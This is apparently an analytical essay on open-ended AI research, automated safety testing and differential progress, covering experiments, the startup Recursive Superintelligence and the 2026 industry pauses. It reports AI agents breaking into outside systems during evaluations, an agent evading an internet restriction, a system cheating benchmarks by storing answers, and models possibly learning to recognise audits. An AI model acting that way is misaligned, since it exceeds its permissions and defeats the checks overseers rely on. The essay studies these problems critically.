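The contest was unequal because the people submitted a written proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try again after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method relied on the same basic mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. So the agents' advantage may have come largely from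 being able to test and adjust.

The check on general ability was also fairly loose. The models' instruction-following scores fell after training for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the test sets were so small that the check could reliably detect only larger drops.

In an early test on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. But the search had been optimising for the same kind of audit, so this result is weaker evidence than success on an unseen test would be.

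### Directed search with free choice of methods

This search was mostly directed. The agents were told which failure to fix and which benchmarks would measure it, and all their work aimed to raise one score. They could, however, invent any training method that followed the rules, and they built on a shared record of earlier attempts, much like the archive in an open-ended search.

The five agents also did not explore very widely. Variants of one approach made up 98 per cent of their methods on sycophancy and 95 per cent on power seeking. Giving the agents different human ideas to start from made their methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts and the results were no better.

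Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to open-ended search by allowing only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently surprising. On power seeking, this search matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks and produced a much safer model in the Petri audit. On sycophancy, it scored better on the benchmarks but worse in the audit, where the model was barely safer than before training. These mixed results make it hard to say whether novelty helps. The main results show that AI can fix known failures, but they are evidence for directed search more than for open-endedness.

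### Values come from the judge

In all of these methods, the search proposes things to try, but something else has to decide which results count as failures. Automated Capability Discovery uses a piece of code or GPT-4o, Gandalf uses the rule about the password, and Chen and colleagues' experiment uses a set of benchmarks.

Suppose an accounting company tells its judge to treat every refusal as a failure. The search would look for requests the model refuses, including requests to hide income from the tax office, and further training would teach the model to help with them. The model would get worse even if the search were just as creative and the patches just as effective.

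Chen and colleagues faced a less extreme version of this choice when they had agents work on ten safety problems at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. They rejected any method that made the model significantly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The table compares the best method that passed with the highest-scoring method they rejected.

| | Best accepted method | Highest-scoring rejected method |
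|---|---|---|
| Overall safety score | 21.61 | 48.02 |
| Gap closed on self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Gap closed on deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Gap closed on child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Refusal of harmless requests (1 to 10, lower is better) | 1.047 | 1.871 |

The rejected method did better on nine of the ten safety problems. Without the rule about harmless requests, the search would probably have selected it. When people wrote that rule, they made a value judgment about how much helpfulness to give up for how much safety.

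The search can still be very useful, because people often recognise a model's bad behaviour when they see it but struggle to find it among millions of possible conversations. Depending on a judge isn't a defect specific to open-ended methods, since directed training also gets its values from outside, through the reward. But this dependence does mean that Clune's argument is about helping people apply values they can already express.

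It also limits the kinds of surprise the search can reveal. For example, a scientist model might set the task of writing a rental contract and score the answer on whether it includes all the usual clauses. If the subject wrote a complete contract that subtly favoured the landlord, the system would log this as a capability, because nobody told the judge to look for bias. Using the same model as scientist, subject and judge makes the problem worse, since a model that doesn't recognise the bias as a fault is unlikely to report it.

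Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, for example, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not revealed how severe the misalignment was. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A wider search might have found the problem earlier, but Anthropic added these tests after learning from the incidents what to look for.

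### Patches and underlying goals

A patch can remove the failures a search has found without changing the goal that caused them. In CoinRun, for example, a search might find many levels where an agent that always runs right misses a coin on a high ledge. After training on those levels, the agent might learn to check ledges but otherwise keep running right.

Chen and colleagues saw something similar when their agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0 per cent on a second, and on a third the model got worse. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's refusals, three groups of agents each optimised a different benchmark. On average, a group's winning method hardly changed the model's scores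 on tests that group had not used.

The main experiment used several benchmarks for each failure, and its improvements did carry over to new tests. This is probably the study's best support for Clune's argument. If patches generalise better when the tests are more varied, a system that keeps inventing different tests could be valuable, even if a directed search then does the patching. But people chose these benchmarks, so the study doesn't show that automatically generated tests would work as well.

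Better scores also stopped leading to safer behaviour at some point. On deception, the Petri audit rated the untrained model 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, while the winner lowered it to 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures in this comparison, so they leave open whether the benefit levels off.

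Even a broad improvement in behaviour doesn't show what a model is pursuing, because the model may have become more honest or may have learned what an audit looks like. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. But they relied on an AI judge to detect this awareness from the conversations, and a model could notice a test without mentioning it. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Shao and colleagues' study of self-improving agents gives some reason to worry that they might not, since practice on ordinary tasks weakened the agents' safety training.

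### The same tasks as training material

A list of things a model can't do can also guide its training. Lu and colleagues mention that a model might improve itself by learning from the challenges their system generates. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) has since built on Lu and colleagues' task generator for this purpose.

Their system, AC/DC, keeps one archive of tasks and another of language models. It creates new models by merging existing ones and slightly altering the result. It favours models that solve many tasks and models whose skills differ from those of better performers. A larger model writes new tasks, making them harder or easier depending on how many of the current models can solve them. The system is much like POET, but with language models instead of walkers and written questions instead of obstacle courses.

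Three of the resulting models, each with 7 billion parameters, together outperformed a model with 72 billion by 3.85 per cent across a range of benchmarks, and a group of eight did so by 9.78 per cent. This comparison favours the groups, because a group gets credit for a question if any member answers it correctly, while the large model has only one attempt. When groups had to give a single answer, one group of three from an older model family did 6.32 per cent worse than a larger model from the same family. But individual models also improved somewhat, and the best evolved model beat the best starting model on a test of general knowledge.

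AC/DC discards models that write gibberish and tasks that no model can solve. These filters keep the search productive, but they don't test whether a model is honest. A developer with a suitable judge could use the same kind of generator to look for dishonesty. Skills are often easier to test, though, because a program can check many of them.

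## Differential progress: whether the research should be advanced

Open-ended methods can speed up both capability research and safety research. The fourth step of the claim is that research which advances capability more than safety should go slower or proceed alongside safety work. Whether this applies to open-endedness research depends on which of the two it speeds up more.

### Where the principle comes from

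Differential progress is the principle of advancing protective work faster than the dangerous capability it protects against. Nick Bostrom proposed a version of it, called differential technological development, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. The order matters even if all the technologies are eventually developed, since a vaccine does far more good if it exists before the virus spreads.

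Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this idea into advice for governments and funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They describe three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies protect people against it, and substitutes bring similar benefits at lower risk, as low-emission energy does.

One possible substitute for self-improving AI is "co-improvement", a proposal that Clark quotes. People and AI systems would jointly set the goals, choose the experiments and design the tests. Its proponents expect it to be easier to steer than direct self-improvement and to find important new ideas faster. If they are right about both, companies should adopt it out of self-interest. The principle of differential progress is needed as a reason to choose co-improvement only if it turns out to be slower.

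In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose testing individual projects by whether they improve safety relative to general capability. They use this comparison because a more capable model often scores better on safety tests just because it is better at most things. Suppose a new training method raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 70 and also raises its general ability. If a larger model trained without the method would have scored 70 at the same general ability, the method has added nothing to safety in this sense. If the larger model would have scored 64, the method has added 6 points.

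The regret-based training that made simulated mice look for cheese does quite well by this test, since it mostly changed what the mice pursued. Nobody can apply the test to the Darwin Gödel Machine because there is no comparable measure of its alignment.

### A race between two rates

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the principle requires. Suppose researchers need to do 40 more units of capability work to build a dangerous AI, and 40 more units of safety work to learn how to make such an AI safe. Each year they do 10 units of capability work and 8 units of safety work. They build the dangerous AI in 4 years, when they have done 4 × 8 = 32 units of safety work and still need 8 more.

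Now suppose open-ended methods raise the yearly rates to 12.5 and 13. Danger comes sooner, after 3.2 years, but by then the researchers have done 3.2 × 13 = 41.6 units of safety work, so safety is just ready. In general, with c for the capability rate and s for the safety rate, danger comes after 40/c years, and the missing safety work at that point is

40 − 40 × (s / c)

or zero if that is negative. So the ratio of the two rates decides whether safety is ready, and neither rate does so alone.

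| What happens | Capability rate | Safety rate | Years until danger | Safety work missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open-ended methods | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Open-ended methods help safety much more | 12.5 | 13 | 3.2 | 0 |
| They help both by a quarter | 12.5 | 10 | 3.2 | 8 |
| They help only capability | 12.5 | 8 | 3.2 | 14.4 |
| No open-ended methods, slower capability work | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

In the second row, capability work speeds up by 25 per cent, so safety work has to speed up by at least 56 per cent to be ready in time. Open-ended methods that help safety only somewhat more than capability would not be enough. The last row reaches the same good outcome without open-ended methods, by slowing capability work down.

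The real rates may be changing quickly for other reasons. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI is roughly doubling the pace at Anthropic. If AI help doubled both rates in the model, to 20 and 16, danger would come in 2 years and safety would still be 8 units short. If it doubled only the capability rate, safety would be 24 units short. In his newsletter *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. This is only one AI system, but if others are similar, AI help is speeding up capability research more than safety research.

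The model leaves out a great deal. Nobody knows how many units remain on either side, or how to measure a unit. The model also assumes a fixed 40 units of safety work, although open-ended systems may be harder to steer. If making them safe took 50 units, the 41.6 in the second row would be 8.4 too few.

Some protective work also doesn't speed up when research does. A parliament still needs about as long to pass a law, and inspectors still need time to learn their jobs, so losing 0.8 years could hurt even if the laboratories finish their safety research on schedule. It's also possible that nobody will use that research.

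The model leaves out the benefits of getting powerful AI sooner, which are central to Clune's case. It also leaves out a possible harm that Clune raised in 2019. Evolution caused untold animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and an AI-generating algorithm might make simulated creatures suffer too, if they can feel anything. Clune asks whether people should ban algorithms that cause such suffering, and leaves the question open. A laboratory could still face this question after finishing all 40 units of safety work.

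### Whether the benefits outweigh the risks

Clune called research on AI-generating algorithms "more dangerous" and asked more people to do it in the same paper. He recognized that this needed explaining and gave several reasons in the paper, then added more in his 2026 essay.

The main argument for advancing the research is that the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks. Clune hopes that superintelligence could cure all diseases, provide everyone with food, clean water and education, and repair the damage people have done to the planet. In 2019 he relied partly on history, arguing that technology has done more good than harm, although he admitted that this technology might be an exception.

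Even if he is right about all this, his argument supports building safe superintelligence at some point, and most of the benefits would still be available a year later. Suppose a good outcome has an 80 per cent chance of happening and would bring 1,000 years of benefits, worth 1 point a year. The expected value is 800 points. If waiting a year meant losing one year of benefits but raised the chance to 81 per cent, the expected value would be 0.81 × 999, or about 809 points, so the delay would be worthwhile.

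People who care mainly about those alive today could reasonably reject this calculation. Around 60 million people die each year, and a parent whose child has leukaemia gets nothing from benefits that arrive too late. On this view delay does much more harm, though a catastrophe would also kill people who are alive today. Clune writes at length about such families in his essay, so the disagreement is partly about whose interests count and partly about how much a year's delay would improve safety.

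Richard Socher, who runs the company that Clune co-founded, is optimistic for another reason. In an interview with Thought Economics, he argues that having several superintelligences would drive the net risk of catastrophe toward zero. If five superintelligences each had a 10 per cent chance of turning out hostile, and their faults were independent, the chance that all five were hostile would be 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one was hostile would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Socher's argument therefore depends on the good ones being able to stop a bad one. It also depends on their faults being independent, and companies that use similar methods and training data would probably build systems with many of the same faults.

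### Whether self-improving AI is inevitable

Clune also believes humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does. He wrote in 2019 that he struggled to think of a powerful technology that people had not invented soon after it became possible.

Human cloning is one possible example of restraint. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. But there is little money in cloning people and a great deal in AI, so this only shows that restraint is possible when few people badly want the technology. Clune's view seems hard to dispute as a prediction about whether AI companies will keep trying.

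It doesn't settle when they will succeed, however, and the outcome in the model above depends on timing. If the dangerous AI came after 5 years instead of 4, with safety work continuing at 8 units a year, the safety work would be done in time. A person can accept that something will happen eventually and still have good reason not to hurry it.

Clune described AI-generating algorithms as a neglected area with very few scientists, and gave this as a reason to join it. That weakens a defense he could offer, that one researcher hardly affects when general AI arrives, which would usually be true in a field with tens of thousands of people. People who invest in a neglected path are partly responsible for the timing if their investment would bring general AI noticeably sooner, and they have much less reason to invest if it would make no difference.

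His 2019 request for investment is conditional on the benefits of getting general AI faster outweighing the risks of getting it this way. So he never meant the argument to rest on inevitability alone. Inevitability matters most for his next point, about who should do the work.

### Whether careful people should build it

If somebody is going to build self-improving AI anyway, Clune wants people who care about safety to build it. He says he respects those who refuse to work on it but feels compelled to try to make it go well.

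Careful groups entering the field would help if they developed the capability first, or if everyone else copied their precautions. They would do harm if they mostly published methods that less careful groups then used. A capable newcomer also gives existing companies another competitor, so groups that enter because they worry about the rush add to it.

The argument also leaves open which part of the work careful people should do. Somebody who cares about safety could study how to steer open-ended systems and leave making them more powerful to others. Clune's examples of useful safety tools, such as the search for prompts that expose a model's weaknesses, came from projects of roughly this kind. He might reply that people outside the leading companies don't get to test the most powerful systems or influence how a company uses them. That is a fair reply, but it is a better reason to join a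 leading company's safety team than to found a company like it.

People also tend to overestimate how careful they are. When any one of many groups can go ahead alone, the group most optimistic about the risks will usually be the one to act, even if most of the others have judged the risks correctly. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Clune discussed the dangers with colleagues at length before publishing in 2019, and reports that "very intelligent people" disagreed with his decision. Reporting this speaks well of his honesty, but the curse applies to situations like his, where one person can publish even though others disagree.

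### Whether publicity helps society prepare

Clune published anyway because he thought society would be better off knowing about this path to general AI, including its dangers, than leaving the knowledge with a few experts. He compares the situation to a 1 per cent chance of an asteroid ending civilisation within a decade or so, and argues that it would be foolish not to start discussing how to track and stop it.

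The asteroid comparison is imperfect because talking about an asteroid doesn't bring it closer, whereas a paper that describes a promising route to general AI and encourages people to pursue it might hasten general AI. The same paper can alert safety researchers to the risk and draw in people who want to build the technology. Its effect on differential progress depends on which group makes more use of it.

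Secrecy also has drawbacks. Without the 2019 paper, outsiders would have known less about what to prepare for, and much of the later writing on the safety of open-ended systems cites it. Publishing the risks in detail and the methods more cautiously might have given most of the benefit. That separation is harder when the product is software. When Clune's company, Recursive, released material from its first experiments, its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* explained that others could then "inspect and build on" the results. The company could not let people inspect the material without also letting them build on it.

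### Developing safety in tandem

Hughes and colleagues favor continuing for a different reason, which is that the solutions to the safety problems "may well depend on the design of the open-ended system". They therefore want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness in tandem. On this view, people who stopped building such systems to work on safety first would have to guess at the design, and might spend years protecting against faults that the real system never had. They also suggest that people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI, much as societies keep inventing norms and institutions.

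This argument clearly has some merit. Researchers needed an agent that takes notes before they could find that its notes on finishing chores make it less cautious. But quite small systems were enough to find this, so the argument justifies building systems to study, while giving little guidance on how fast anyone should make them more powerful.

Some safety work may not depend on the design. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit that wants to state safety properties precisely in advance and then invent mechanisms that guarantee them, as cryptographers do. It argues that tests can find failures but can't rule out whole classes of failure. It is doubtful that anyone can define "harmless" precisely enough for this, but if the approach works for even a few properties, that research could start before anyone settles on a design.

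"In tandem" is also weaker than differential progress, because safety work that starts behind capability work has to go faster to be ready in time. If safety has 50 units left to go, capability has 40 left before it becomes dangerous, and both advance 10 units a year, safety will still be 10 units short when the danger arrives.

Unlike the prediction that benefits will outweigh risks, the promise to work in tandem is one people can check by looking at what the field publishes and funds. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* describes research that combines safety and open-endedness as "under-explored" but gives no count of papers. One could make a rough count by going through every paper from a few years of the field's main workshops and recording how many measured any effect on safety and how many had safety as their main subject. The second number would probably be small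 at first in any young field, so its trend would be more informative than its level. None of the five systems compared earlier came with an alignment score, which is not encouraging.

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* also considers what opponents could say: that present systems are too weak to do much harm, so safety work should wait until the dangers are concrete, and that too much caution would hold the field back. In the model, waiting a year to start safety work would mean losing 8 units, which researchers would have to make up later, when capability might be advancing faster. Opponents could also say that safety measures are futile because open-ended systems are uncontrollable, but if that were true, it would be a strong reason not to build powerful ones.

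### Recursive Superintelligence

Recursive Superintelligence is a more demanding test of the promise, because its founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, who both made it. Rocktäschel co-wrote Hughes and colleagues' paper. GV, one of the company's investors, lists six other founders on its page *Recursive Superintelligence*: Socher, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Tim Shi. Four of the company's employees worked with Clune on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

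Recursive Superintelligence was four months old in April 2026, when The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million* described its aim as an AI that keeps improving itself without human involvement. The company launched publicly in May with $650 million, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. In its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company predicts that the "fastest path to superintelligence" will be AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. GV says the first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI itself before moving on to medicine, batteries and fusion.

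In July the company signed a $410 million contract for computing from Amazon Web Services. Dina (2026) reports in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that this was about two-thirds of the money the company had raised, when it had about 25 staff. Socher said the company cares less about headcount than about "agent count".

Its first published results came from three benchmarks, none of which measures safety. Two involve training small language models, and one involves making programs run faster on AI chips. On one benchmark, the system cut the time needed to train a model to a fixed standard from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Amazon (2026) presents this work as beating a human record on a two-year-old leaderboard. The improvement is modest, at under 3 per cent, but many skilled people had already worked on the task.

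The company does have to deal with cheating by its system, a problem that safety researchers also study. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, the system tried to cheat on all three benchmarks, for instance by storing answers or exploiting how the tests measured time. The company responded with stricter automatic checks, which it keeps improving along with the system. It had a commercial reason to do this, since a program that only looks faster is worthless.

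Recursive has promised a lot about safety in general without being specific. Its home page says that it will "prioritize safety" and that its system must help humanity flourish. Clune writes in his essay that the company will scale up its safety efforts "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. Neither text gives a budget, names a team, or describes a result that would make the company stop. Increasing safety work as the need appears is also close to the opposite of differential progress, which means developing protections first.

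None of this shows that the company is neglecting safety. It was less than a year old when it published these statements, and some of the computing it has bought may go to safety experiments. But its founders could easily make the promise checkable by publishing the share of computing that goes to safety work, or by reporting how often their agents refuse harmful requests before and after each round of self-improvement.

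### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence that AI development can be slowed. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Some of Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

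OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October.

So companies can stop, at least briefly, even with a great deal of money at stake. But these companies acted alone and after something had gone wrong, which is easier than agreeing with competitors to slow down when everything seems fine. The pauses were also short. In the model, closing a gap of 8 units takes a year without capability work, so a two-week pause closes about 0.3 units, and only if safety work continues at its usual rate. Some of these pauses also stopped evaluations, which are part of the safety work.

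By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* also covers new models from Anthropic and Google, so competition at the end of autumn was much as before. The companies' warnings had grown stronger, however. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about self-improving AI while working to build it.

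The most prominent call to slow down came from inside the industry. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, but neither company could deliver the other two proposals alone.

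According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Amodei has since written a second part that sets out what he thinks legislation should contain, and OpenAI has begun to allow some form of embedded evaluator. OpenAI has also suggested measuring progress for this purpose by the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves.

Perplexity would miss much of what open-ended methods contribute. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved while its language model stayed frozen, so the model's perplexity could not have changed. An agreement that limited progress in perplexity would leave companies free to improve the programs around their models, and might even push them to do so. An evaluator working inside the company would be more likely to notice those improvements.

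An agreement among the largest companies might also leave out smaller ones. Recursive Superintelligence has few staff but a large computing contract, and a company that has committed most of its money to computing has a strong reason to keep using it. However, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* notes that only a few companies have the resources to run open-ended AI on a large scale. This should make the most expensive projects easier to find and check than a technology anyone could develop at home.

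### Slowing part of the research

Slowing open-endedness research alone might achieve little. If directed training can reach the same capabilities almost as soon, companies would develop them without open-ended search, and safety researchers would lose whatever the field could have contributed. In the invented example, shutting down the field would remove 2.5 units a year of capability work and 5 of safety work, leaving safety 8 units short again. A slowdown makes more sense if open-ended methods add a lot to capability and little to safety, as in the fourth row of the table, where ending them would reduce the shortage from 14.4 units to 8.

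The available evidence doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. The gains in capability are well documented. The help for safety is real but comes from a few narrow experiments, and much of it depended on people stating the goal in advance. Reaching the 56 per cent in the example would take an unusually large effect on safety work, and nothing so far suggests one. This makes it hard to defend speeding up the whole field as a safety measure, rather than for its other benefits.

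Funders could, however, treat different parts of the field differently. They could pay for searches for failures, training environments that expose wrong goals, and experiments on steering, all of which are possible with small systems. They could be much slower to pay for larger self-improving agents selected only for their capability scores. Differential progress supports this division better than it supports slowing or encouraging the whole field.

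Some research will cross this division. Dai and colleagues, for example, used a tool for testing models to make more capable ones. A funder can't prevent this, but it can require researchers who report a gain in capability to also report a safety measure taken before and after the gain. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* similarly asks funders to press researchers on the risks of their work and governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. It accepts that putting safety first might slow the field down. The reporting rule would slow it far less, since researchers who already run their agents through hundreds of coding problems would only have to add some problems that the agents should refuse.
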